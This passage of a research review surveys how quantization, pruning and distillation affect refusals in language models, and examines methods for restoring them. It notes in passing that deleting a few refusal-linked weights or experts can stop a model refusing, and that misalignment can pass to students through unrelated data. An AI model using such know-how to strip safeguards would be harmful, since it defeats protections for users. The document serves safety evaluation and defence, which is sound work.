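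The jailbreak results are the least reliable part of the combined score. The judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies, compared with 91% of replies overall. Some jailbreak scores may also be copying errors. Three versions of Qwen score exactly 35.00, and several other jailbreak scores match refusal scores in the same data to two decimals, even though the two tests use different numbers of prompts. GPTQ's poor safety scores, described earlier, come mostly from these jailbreak results. On direct requests for harmful help, the GPTQ build of Llama refused slightly more often than the original.

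### Deleting weights chosen for their effect on safety

At the same level of pruning, the choice of what to remove can greatly change how often a model refuses. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, compared three ways of removing 30% of the input channels in selected layers of Llama-2-7B. The model refused 32% of the time with random pruning, 38% with a standard method, and 57% with a method that keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts. The study is small, and some of its other figures differ between the text and the tables.

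Pruning can also reduce harmful output below its original level. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for weights in Mistral-7B that were more active in unsafe replies than in safe ones, and deleted about 3% of the model's weights in several rounds. Unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0% and the model's score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. When they deleted 3% in a single pass, spread evenly over the model, unsafe replies fell only to 11.2% and usefulness fell to 2.70. In a model with 23 billion parameters, the method reduced unsafe replies from 15.8% to 3.8%.

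Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed to remove far less. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, deleting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model) sharply reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks. Deleting random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. The models largely kept their general ability, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Over-refusal can't explain the whole result, because harmful answers also became much rarer in models whose ability to refuse Orgad and colleagues had already removed.

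Pruning weights chosen by their role can also make a model less safe. Patel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei and others in which deleting 3% of a model's parameters was enough to compromise its safety. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. According to research cited in *SafeStart* (2026), removing a few experts linked to refusal can also stop such a model from refusing. *SafeStart* itself is about servers that use fewer experts per token to save time, and it treats lost refusals as an overlooked drawback of doing so.

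But refusal doesn't always depend on a few identifiable parts. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* identified 30 components that seemed critical for safety and pruned them at 50%. The model then gave real refusals to 32.5% of the prompts, compared with 32.6% when randomly chosen components were pruned instead.

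## Do distilled models inherit their teacher's safety behaviour?

A distilled model doesn't automatically inherit its teacher's refusals. It can learn to refuse from the teacher's outputs, from its starting model's earlier training, or from safety training added afterwards. If all of these contain few refusals, the distilled model will probably refuse less than its teacher, even if it becomes very good at maths.

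### What the student learns to match

The usual training loss, which the student's training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

L = (1 − a) × CE + a × KL

CE, the cross-entropy, is −ln q for the next token of a reference answer, where q is the probability the student gives that token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher, is Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token i. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher's probabilities affect the loss.

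Suppose a teacher opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusing token 90% of the time and a compliant one 10% of the time, while the student opens with each 50% of the time. KL is then 0.37. If the reference answer begins with a refusal, CE is 0.69, and with a = 0.5 the loss is 0.53. Once the student also opens with the refusing token 90% of the time, KL falls to zero and CE to 0.11.

Many developers train the student only on answers the teacher wrote, not on the teacher's probabilities. This works even if they can see only the teacher's text. Over many samples, the student would still learn to refuse about 90% of the time, but each example shows only one of the teacher's possible answers.

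With either method, the student learns about refusing only from prompts that call for a refusal. If every prompt is a maths problem, the teacher's outputs will contain no refusals, even if it would refuse every harmful request.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025, along with six students based on Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained the students on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning (training that rewards good replies). About three quarters of the examples were maths or code, and most of the rest were general tasks such as writing, factual questions and role-play. The paper lists no safety category, so refusals were probably rare in the training data.

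DeepSeek put these examples together before the last stage of R1's training, which rewarded harmless replies. The students therefore learned from text that predates this part of R1's safety training.

Even the finished R1 was a poor teacher for refusals. On DeepSeek's own 1,120 safety questions, 25.2% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but isn't a reasoning model. With jailbreak text added, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek's official service adds a filter that reduces R1's jailbreak rate to 4.3%, but the filter is separate from the model, so a student can't inherit it.

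The students did inherit much of R1's reasoning ability. On AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%, and even the smallest solved 28.9%, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%.

### Comparing the students with R1 and with earlier models

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared all six students with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family, using risky questions in Chinese on topics such as discrimination. Many replies were neither refusals nor harmful, so the refusal and harm rates don't add up to 100%. The figures for R1 are calculated from the published averages.

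| Student | Refused, instruction-tuned model | Refused, student | Harmful, instruction-tuned model | Harmful, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
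| R1 itself | – | about 67.6% | – | about 0.7% |

Every student refused less often than R1. On average, the students refused only slightly less often than the instruction-tuned models (59.4% against 60.7%), and they also gave fewer harmful replies (3.1% against 5.6%). The percentages imply that the test had about 460 questions, so even the largest fall in refusals, 4.5 points for Qwen 14B, could be partly due to chance. The share of replies that handled the question responsibly fell more clearly, by about 13 points for the 7B and 14B Qwen models.

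DeepSeek's paper lists untuned base models as the starting points for five of the six students. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues treat the instruction-tuned models as the starting points for all six, but the other five students can't have lost the refusals of the models in the table, because they didn't start with those refusals.

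Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested that student, its starting model and R1. The table gives the share of safe outcomes on four sets of harmful tasks:

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | Its R1 student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
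| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on every test. The 7-point fall on the policy test is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the test had 5,694 prompts, and the 27-point fall on the code test is far too large to be due to chance. The student was also less safe than R1 on those two tests, although it was safer than R1 on cyberattacks. It fully or partly refused 5.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 3.2%, so it had not simply become more willing to answer everything.

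A refusal rate alone doesn't measure changes in how useful a model's unsafe answers are. When both models gave an unsafe answer to a policy question, two automatic raters judged the student's more helpful to the person asking. In the phishing test, the student's average score for social engineering skill rose from 1.61 to 1.96 out of 5, while R1 scored 2.89.

Part of the loss may come from how reasoning models reply. Zhou and colleagues observed that the R1 models usually refuse only if their written reasoning identifies the request as unsafe, whereas ordinary chat models refuse immediately. Safety training mostly affects the start of a reply, so a student that has learned to reason first may skip the point where its starting model would have refused.

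On the Chinese test, however, the same student refused slightly more often than Llama-3.3-70B and gave fewer harmful replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama models had seen little Chinese text and that the distillation examples made up for this. If so, distillation can weaken safety behaviour in one language while improving it in another.

Some published results for "DeepSeek-R1" are for a student model distilled from it. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta and Ugarte (2025) report that the 70-billion-parameter student gave unsafe replies to 12% of 1,260 test prompts, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

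### Missing refusals or small size?

Llama-3.3-70B and its R1 student are the same size, so the student's safety losses in the English tests must come from the training. The comparison can't separate the effect of training without refusals from the effect of switching to written reasoning.

Size seems to matter more in the Chinese results, where the share of harmful replies falls steadily from 7.1% in the smallest Qwen student to 0.9% in the largest. But the share fell even more steeply across the instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 15.8% to zero, so distillation didn't create the trend. The two smallest Qwen students also belong to a maths-specialised Qwen line, which could account for some of their harmful replies. The Llama students don't follow the trend.

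The best evidence that small models can learn to refuse comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained all six students further on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with written reasoning. The students' average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, above the instruction-tuned models' 60.7% and almost level with R1's 67.6%. Harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, the retrained students averaged 83.1%, compared with R1's 71.4%.

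Students can therefore match or exceed their teacher on some safety measures if their training includes suitable examples. This training reduced their ability only slightly, with scores on a programming test falling by 0.3 to 4.1 points. But R1 improved even more from the same training, reaching a refusal rate of about 81%. The study didn't measure over-refusal, so the trained models might also refuse some harmless questions.

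### The chat template used in training

A student that already refuses harmful requests well can refuse fewer of them after distillation on harmless data, and the format of that data affects the size of the drop. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into chat models with 2 to 3 billion. Both teachers and students had already had safety training. The researchers trained the students on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, using the loss above with a = 0.5.

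They trained each student once with its usual chat template and once on plain text without the template's markers, then tested both versions in the chat template. They also fine-tuned the students on the same data without a teacher. The table gives compliance rates on two sets of harmful requests:

| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
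|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Compliance was higher with the chat template than with plain text in all six comparisons, and Gemma's more than tripled on SORRY-Bench. In both Qwen tests and in Gemma's SORRY-Bench test, training without a teacher raised compliance about as much as distillation did, so the likely cause in those cases is further training on data without refusals. The main exception is Llama on HarmBench, where distillation raised compliance by 17 points more than training without a teacher.

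The students also learned less from plain text. Gemma's score for similarity to reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain text, but to 30.2 with the template. A mixture of half plain and half templated examples raised it to 29.6, nearly the full gain, and resulted in a SORRY-Bench compliance rate of 38.9%.

Budathoki and colleagues recommend training on plain text when safety is the main concern, but their results show a problem with this advice. When they also tested the models without the chat template, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before training. On HarmBench, it complied with 34.8% of requests, compared with 27.6% for the student trained with the template. Some of the damage therefore appears mainly in the format used for training, and testing only with the chat template can miss it.

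They also conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. Compliance rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points when only the student used the chat template, and changed by less than 1 point when only the teacher used it. But these effects are much smaller than the rises of up to 35 points when both used it. The Llama student even complied less on HarmBench with mismatched templates (11.4% or 13.4%) than when both models used plain text (29.8%). A student may learn less from a teacher that sees a different format. The published results don't include ability scores for the mismatched pairs, which would help to test this explanation.

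The refusal direction moved much further in students trained with the chat template than in those trained on plain text. Its similarity to the original was between 0.53 and 0.75 with the template, and at least 0.97 with plain text. As with quantization, a model could become less safe even when its refusal direction barely changed. The Llama student trained on plain text had a similarity of 0.97, yet its HarmBench compliance more than doubled.

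### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Students also copy a teacher's errors, perhaps more readily than its correct answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) tested this by training more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models.

Two models trained on the same task will often make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore compared each student with two kinds of control. One had the same design and starting weights as the teacher but was trained independently, on the data in a different order. The other was distilled using equal probabilities for every answer, which contain no information, instead of the teacher's probabilities. They then measured how much more often the student agreed with the teacher than the controls did, separately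 for questions the teacher got right and wrong.

In one image test, the teachers had trained on randomly altered pictures and classified about 64% of the test images correctly. When the teacher's weight in the loss (a) was 0.9, students agreed with these teachers' wrong answers about 12 percentage points more often than the controls did. Agreement on correct answers rose by only about 3 points, judging from the overall agreement figures. The difference between these two increases usually grew with the teacher's weight. When the teachers had fitted their training data almost perfectly, students copied very little from them, whether correct or wrong.

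Some of this imbalance is expected. A student can learn correct answers from the data as well as from the teacher, so the controls already agree with most of the teacher's correct answers, which leaves less room for agreement to increase. The student can usually learn the teacher's particular mistakes only from the teacher. The controls with uninformative probabilities were often more accurate than the real students, which suggests that distillation can improve a model without passing on much of the teacher's knowledge.

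None of these experiments involved refusals. If the pattern holds for chat models, a teacher's occasional harmful answers could reach the student more reliably than its good behaviour. Developers can reduce that risk by removing harmful answers from the training data, but this doesn't always work, because a trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

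In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too, although they contained no references to owls. Misalignment, meaning a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour, can spread in the same way.

Their explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. For a small Δ, the outputs of the two models differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

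Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

Distillation can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, though it may not move it closer. This argument applies only when both models start from the same weights, because the same change to different starting weights can have a different effect.

Later experiments mostly support the condition, but not as an absolute rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from a different model family did not.

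*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, and found that the preference transferred weakly to another model family. A Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture for transfer to occur. A shared starting model therefore seems to make transfer much stronger, but doesn't seem to be necessary.

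Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it does, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that it can occur without LoRA.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students learned from a misaligned teacher whose openly misaligned answers had been filtered out. They still became misaligned, though less so than the teacher. Training on the teacher's text passed on less misalignment than matching its full probabilities, which give the student more information about the teacher.

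These findings suggest that hidden transfer is weak in the DeepSeek-R1 students, which learned from text and started from different models than R1. Their safety problems more likely come from the visible content of their training data. A company that distils one version of its own model into another has more reason to worry about hidden traits. But it can't count on refusals transferring the same way. The Minitron students in *UniComp* were cut down from their teacher's own network but still scored less than half as well as the original Llama on refusing harmful requests.

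## Can refusal be preserved or restored?

Several methods can restore most of the refusals a model loses through quantization, further training or high-temperature sampling. In the best published results, compliance with harmful requests falls from more than 40% to a few percent. But almost all the evidence comes from each method's developers, and most of them didn't check whether the repaired model also refuses more harmless requests. As described earlier, using a separate scale for each channel can protect refusals from KV cache rounding, and retraining can restore them after pruning. The remedies below act during quantization, after it, at sampling time or during safety training.

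### Pushing the quantized model away from its base model

Most quantizers try to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible, without giving refusals any special weight. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second goal (PTQ stands for post-training quantization). Their method compares the quantized model with the original chat model and with the base model that the developer started from before chat training. The loss is

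L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_quant) − α × KL(p_base ‖ p_quant)

The first term is a KL divergence that pulls the quantized model towards the chat model. The second has a minus sign, so it pushes the quantized model away from the base model, which has had no safety training. The first term covers only the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities chat training changed most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

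The method uses this loss to choose a matrix T that multiplies the weights W, while its inverse multiplies the inputs X:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Without rounding, the two matrices cancel. With rounding, T affects which errors the quantizer makes.

The loss can be lower when the quantized model refuses more often than the chat model does. Suppose that the chat model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and the base model 30% of the time. The loss, where lower is better, is −0.14 if the quantized model refuses 70% of the time, −0.77 at 90% and −1.82 at 99%. Wee and colleagues state that, with α = 1 and all tokens included, the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but the same example contradicts this. When they tried that version, perplexity rose above 69,000. In their final method, the quantized model probably exceeds the chat model's refusal rate only slightly,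 because T can only affect the rounding errors.

Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding weights alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on SafetyBench at full precision, 57.5% with only the pull towards the chat model, and 60.1% with the push added. The push raised the score by only 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. Llama-3.1-8B's larger gain may be partly because they chose their settings by testing that model on SafetyBench. With α at 0.5 instead of 0.75, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1%.

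SafetyBench is also a weak test of refusal, since its multiple-choice questions didn't detect an abliterated model in Kharinaev and colleagues' study. Wee and colleagues show AdvBench results only for Qwen2-7B, where their build resisted harmful requests better than the other quantized builds. Quantizing a 7-billion-parameter model with their method took about 26 minutes, compared with 22 for the same quantizer without the new loss, and the method doesn't slow the finished model. It requires the base model, which developers don't always release.

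### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes leaving the weights that matter most for safety and fairness unrounded. For each weight, it measures how sensitive a loss is to small changes in that weight, using the average squared gradient over 128 examples. The safety score is

S = I_safety − β × I_general

where I_safety is the sensitivity on AdvBench and I_general is the sensitivity on ordinary instructions. With β = 1, a weight with sensitivities of 5 and 4 scores 1, while a weight with sensitivities of 3 and 0.5 scores 2.5. The method therefore favours weights that matter more for safety than for everything else. It adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and lets AWQ round the rest to 4.

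The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. HEx-PHI is a set of 300 harmful requests, and the test scores the model on its worst reply to each request across 49 decoding settings.

| Measure | Full precision | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI requests fulfilled | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Safe replies, MultiJail in English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Safe replies, MultiJail in Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
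| Safe replies, MultiJail in Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

The Korean and Arabic results go beyond preservation. The protected build mixes original weights with rounded ones, so there is no obvious reason for it to be 50 points safer than the original. Its rounding errors may by chance make the model refuse more often in those languages. If so, it may also refuse harmless requests in Korean and Arabic, which the study didn't test. Gains in the other two models were much smaller.

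The method also loses most of quantization's memory savings. With 60% of weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, more than in an 8-bit build. Most audits found that 8-bit rounding hardly changes average safety. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits and worked about as well on HEx-PHI, with 6.7% of requests fulfilled. But keeping some weights at higher precision doesn't always help, as Kaya's mixed 4- and 6-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B showed.

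### Calibration data and further training

*Q-resafe* first audits how the data used in quantization affect safety. It covers three methods that involve further training. AQLM adjusts the model after rounding, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains a small set of added weights on top of a 4-bit model. The training data were ordinary conversations, ten examples that taught the model to be "absolutely obedient", or ten harmful requests with harmful answers.

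The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled at 4 bits. The original full-precision model fulfilled 0.3%. The last row gives the share after the repair described in the next part.

| Version | Ordinary conversations | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, trained on the same data | not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
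| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Q-resafe repair | 1.8% | 13.6% | 13.5% |

The 16-bit row shows that most of the damage from the obedience and harmful examples comes from the training, although *Q-resafe* attributes these losses to quantization. The test for the obedience examples also used a system prompt that demanded obedience, which would raise compliance further.

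There is no 16-bit comparison for ordinary conversations, but the 8-bit versions fulfilled 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7% of the requests, almost the same as the 4-bit versions. Rounding errors are much smaller at 8 bits, so if rounding had caused the loss, the loss should have been much smaller too. This supports the earlier suggestion that such methods make models less safe more through further training than through rounding.

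AWQ involves no further training. The audit reports that its 4-bit AWQ build fulfilled up to 42.4% of requests, compared with 0.3% for the original model, but only the AWQ test varied the sampling settings to find failures. When the full-precision model was sampled the same way, it fulfilled 25.1%, so the increase under matched sampling was about 17 points. That is still more than most other audits found for AWQ.

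### Training the quantized model to prefer the original's replies

The repair in *Q-resafe* uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. It sends each prompt in a calibration set to both models and labels the full-precision model's reply as better (y⁺) and the quantized model's reply as worse (y⁻). No person has to judge the replies. The loss for each pair is

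L = −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

Here π is the probability that the model being repaired gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before the repair, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the original model's reply becomes more likely relative to the quantized model's reply.

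The repair updates only the weights that score highest on |weight × gradient|, a measure called SNIP, and recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps. By default it updates 60% of the weights, so it isn't a very selective edit:

| Share of weights updated | Requests fulfilled | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2% | – |

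Selecting weights saves time but doesn't make the model safer than ordinary DPO does. In another comparison, both methods reduced a QLoRA model's compliance to 2.4%, but the selective version took 1.2 GPU hours instead of 3.8. The safety gain therefore seems to come mostly from the preference pairs. This is slightly surprising, since ordinary conversations contain few refusals. The quantized model's replies may differ from the original's in many small ways, and training it to undo those differences may restore the refusals too.

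The repair also reduced compliance in three formats from a popular quantization library, from 19.2–35.2% to 5.2–6.0%. At 2 bits, compliance was still 12.4% after the repair. All of these rates are above the original 0.3%.

### Using quantization to repair a fine-tuned model

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses damage from fine-tuning rather than from rounding. A company might fine-tune a chat model on its own data, accidentally weaken its refusals, and then quantize it. The method restores refusals during quantization.

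It first trains a simple linear classifier on each layer of the original chat model, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. With h for a layer's activations, the classifier computes w·h + b, which is positive for harmful prompts. The quantizer then adjusts its scales and clipping limits with two goals. For harmless prompts, it keeps each layer's output close to that of the unrounded fine-tuned model. For harmful prompts, it reduces

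ln(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

which moves their activations further onto the harmful side. Calibration needs 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, but no examples of good refusals.

After fine-tuning on instructions of which 5% were harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 40.4% of the test requests. An 8-bit version made with this method did so for 7.9%. With 10% harmful data, the share fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary 8-bit rounding seldom changes compliance much, so most of the improvement probably comes from the second goal.

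The method took 1.4 GPU hours and only 7 GB of memory for the 7-billion-parameter model. With 4-bit weights, 13.6% of the model's replies were harmful. When activations were also quantized to 4 bits, only 2.9% of replies were harmful, but the model had become incoherent and its MMLU score had fallen to 28.4%. Tan and colleagues rightly dismiss that safety result as meaningless.

These results fit Kaya's findings about rounding patterns, except that this method deliberately searches for a pattern that favours refusal.

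### Checking for a refusal before sampling

The decoding method that Howard and colleagues propose leaves the weights alone. Before sampling at a high temperature, the software checks whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding:

1. It starts a draft reply with greedy decoding and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings after each token. A draft that begins with "I" could still become "I cannot help".
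2. If the draft no longer matches the start of any opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the chosen temperature.
3. If the draft still matches when it ends or reaches the length limit, the software returns it as the refusal.

The check adds only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time, because most drafts that aren't refusals end after a few tokens and the software reuses the prompt's KV cache. Writing a full greedy reply first would nearly double the response time. A variant that uses the model's activations to predict whether it will refuse, and skips the draft when the prediction is confident, adds at most 0.5%.

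At a temperature of 2, an average of 98.3% of refusals under greedy decoding remained refusals, up from the 91.9% reported earlier. The share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries fell from as high as 38.2% to between 1.5% and 11.9%.

The software discards the draft and samples from the unchanged probabilities, so answers stay as diverse as before. This held for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the models answered under greedy decoding. Screening prompts with a separate safety classifier, Shieldstral, preserved a similar share of refusals but less diversity. On one test set, it used greedy decoding for 40% to 53% of the prompts that the models would have answered.

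The method relies on a list of refusal wordings to recognise when a model is refusing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the list missed 20.3% of refusals under greedy decoding, and about a fifth of those missed refusals became non-refusals when sampled. A quantized build might need a new list, since Kadadekar found that builds with fewer refusals open them in more varied ways. The method can't help with a harmful request that the model fulfils under greedy decoding.

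### Safety training that withstands small changes

Developers could instead make refusals more robust before anyone changes the configuration. In an early attempt, Huang and colleagues trained a model on replies sampled under many decoding settings, which made their attack less successful but didn't stop it.

Liu and colleagues try to protect refusals against small changes to the weights. After ordinary safety training, they add a short stage of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to improve a model by testing nearby versions of it. With θ for the weights, f for the loss on safety data, v for random noise and β for its size, the estimate is

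g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β)

Training then moves the weights a small step against g. Over many steps, this lowers both the model's loss and the average loss of nearby copies with noise added to their weights.

Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in how much the loss rises when noise is added to their weights. Noise of size ρ in a single weight raises the loss by about ρ²h/2 on average, where h is the curvature of the loss. With ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.01 if h is 2 and by about 1 if h is 200.

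Zeroth-order optimization needs smaller steps as the number of weights grows, so it would be too slow for all of safety training. Liu and colleagues use it only at the end, on the layers where noise or rounding raises the safety loss most. They report that a few steps make safety behaviour more robust with modest extra computation. They also prove that if ordinary training has already reached a point where the loss is flat, one small enough step reduces the average harm from noise.

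The proof is about random noise and average loss, so its implications for quantization are limited. Kaya's comparison of rounding errors with random noise suggests that a model could become more robust to noise on average and still be vulnerable to the rounding errors in one quantized build.

### Over-refusal, general ability and replication

None of the four quantization remedies comes with a test of whether the model refuses more harmless requests. This omission matters most for methods that push a model towards refusal, such as the contrastive loss and *Q-realign*. Refusal-gated decoding carries a smaller risk because it rarely refuses anything the model would answer under greedy decoding. But it preserves mistaken refusals, including some that sampling would occasionally have turned into useful answers.

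General ability held up fairly well in tests by the remedies' developers. The table gives one example for each quantization remedy. The full-precision figure in the last row is for the fine-tuned model before the repair.

| Remedy, model and measure | Full precision | Quantized without remedy | Quantized with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, Llama-3.1-8B, average of 11 tests | 68.0% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
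| Protected weights, Llama-3.1-8B, wins against an older model | 66.8% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Q-resafe repair, Llama-2-7B, chat quality out of 10 | 6.65 | 6.44 | 7.14 |
| Q-realign, Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 47.9% | – | 47.2% |

These scores would show if a model refused most requests, but they could easily miss new refusals limited to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The inventors of these remedies tested each one on at least two model families, but most of them on a narrower range of quantization formats. Wee and colleagues tested only 4-bit weights with 4-bit activations. Weight protection was designed around AWQ. In its one test with GPTQ, it reduced the share of HEx-PHI requests that Qwen-2.5-7B fulfilled from 15.0% to 13.7%, a difference of four requests. *Q-resafe* tested its repair on the widest range of formats, but only with Llama 2 and Gemma, which are both old models now.

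No independent group appears to have replicated any of these remedies in full. The closest attempt, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested the SNIP scores from *Q-resafe* as another way to choose which weights to keep at 16 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, SNIP did better on one set of harmful requests and worse on HEx-PHI, whether 20%, 40% or 60% of the weights were protected. The test didn't include the preference training, which seems to be the more important part of *Q-resafe*.

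Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that SNIP finds the weights that matter most for safety. They compared its scores with how much safety declined when noise or rounding disturbed one layer at a time. The layers that SNIP ranked as important were often not the ones where the disturbance did the most harm.

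## When can a safety evaluation of one configuration be relied on for another?

A safety result for one configuration applies most reliably to another when someone has run the same prompts on both and the results differed by no more than a limit set in advance. Few builds come with such a comparison. Without one, some researchers would retest every build, while others would accept ordinary quantized builds of models with strong safety training. A third option is to use a short test to decide which builds need a full one.

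### Testing every build

Ferrara argued in August 2026 that an evaluation is valid only for the version the evaluators ran. Ferrara therefore wants developers to re-evaluate quantized builds and treat compression as a change to the product.

The best argument for this view is that nobody has found a dependable way to predict which builds will change. Kaya found that neither the number of bits per weight nor the loss in text prediction could dependably predict this. Kaya recommends using 8-bit builds where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit build directly with the original.

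Kadadekar reaches a similar conclusion from the 51-configuration audit described earlier, which rejected some builds after checking their safety results and the judge's labels:

| Format | Builds tested | Builds rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 5 |

Kadadekar does not call even Q5_K_M safe in general, and recommends running safety tests alongside quality tests because quality tests can miss a drop in refusals.

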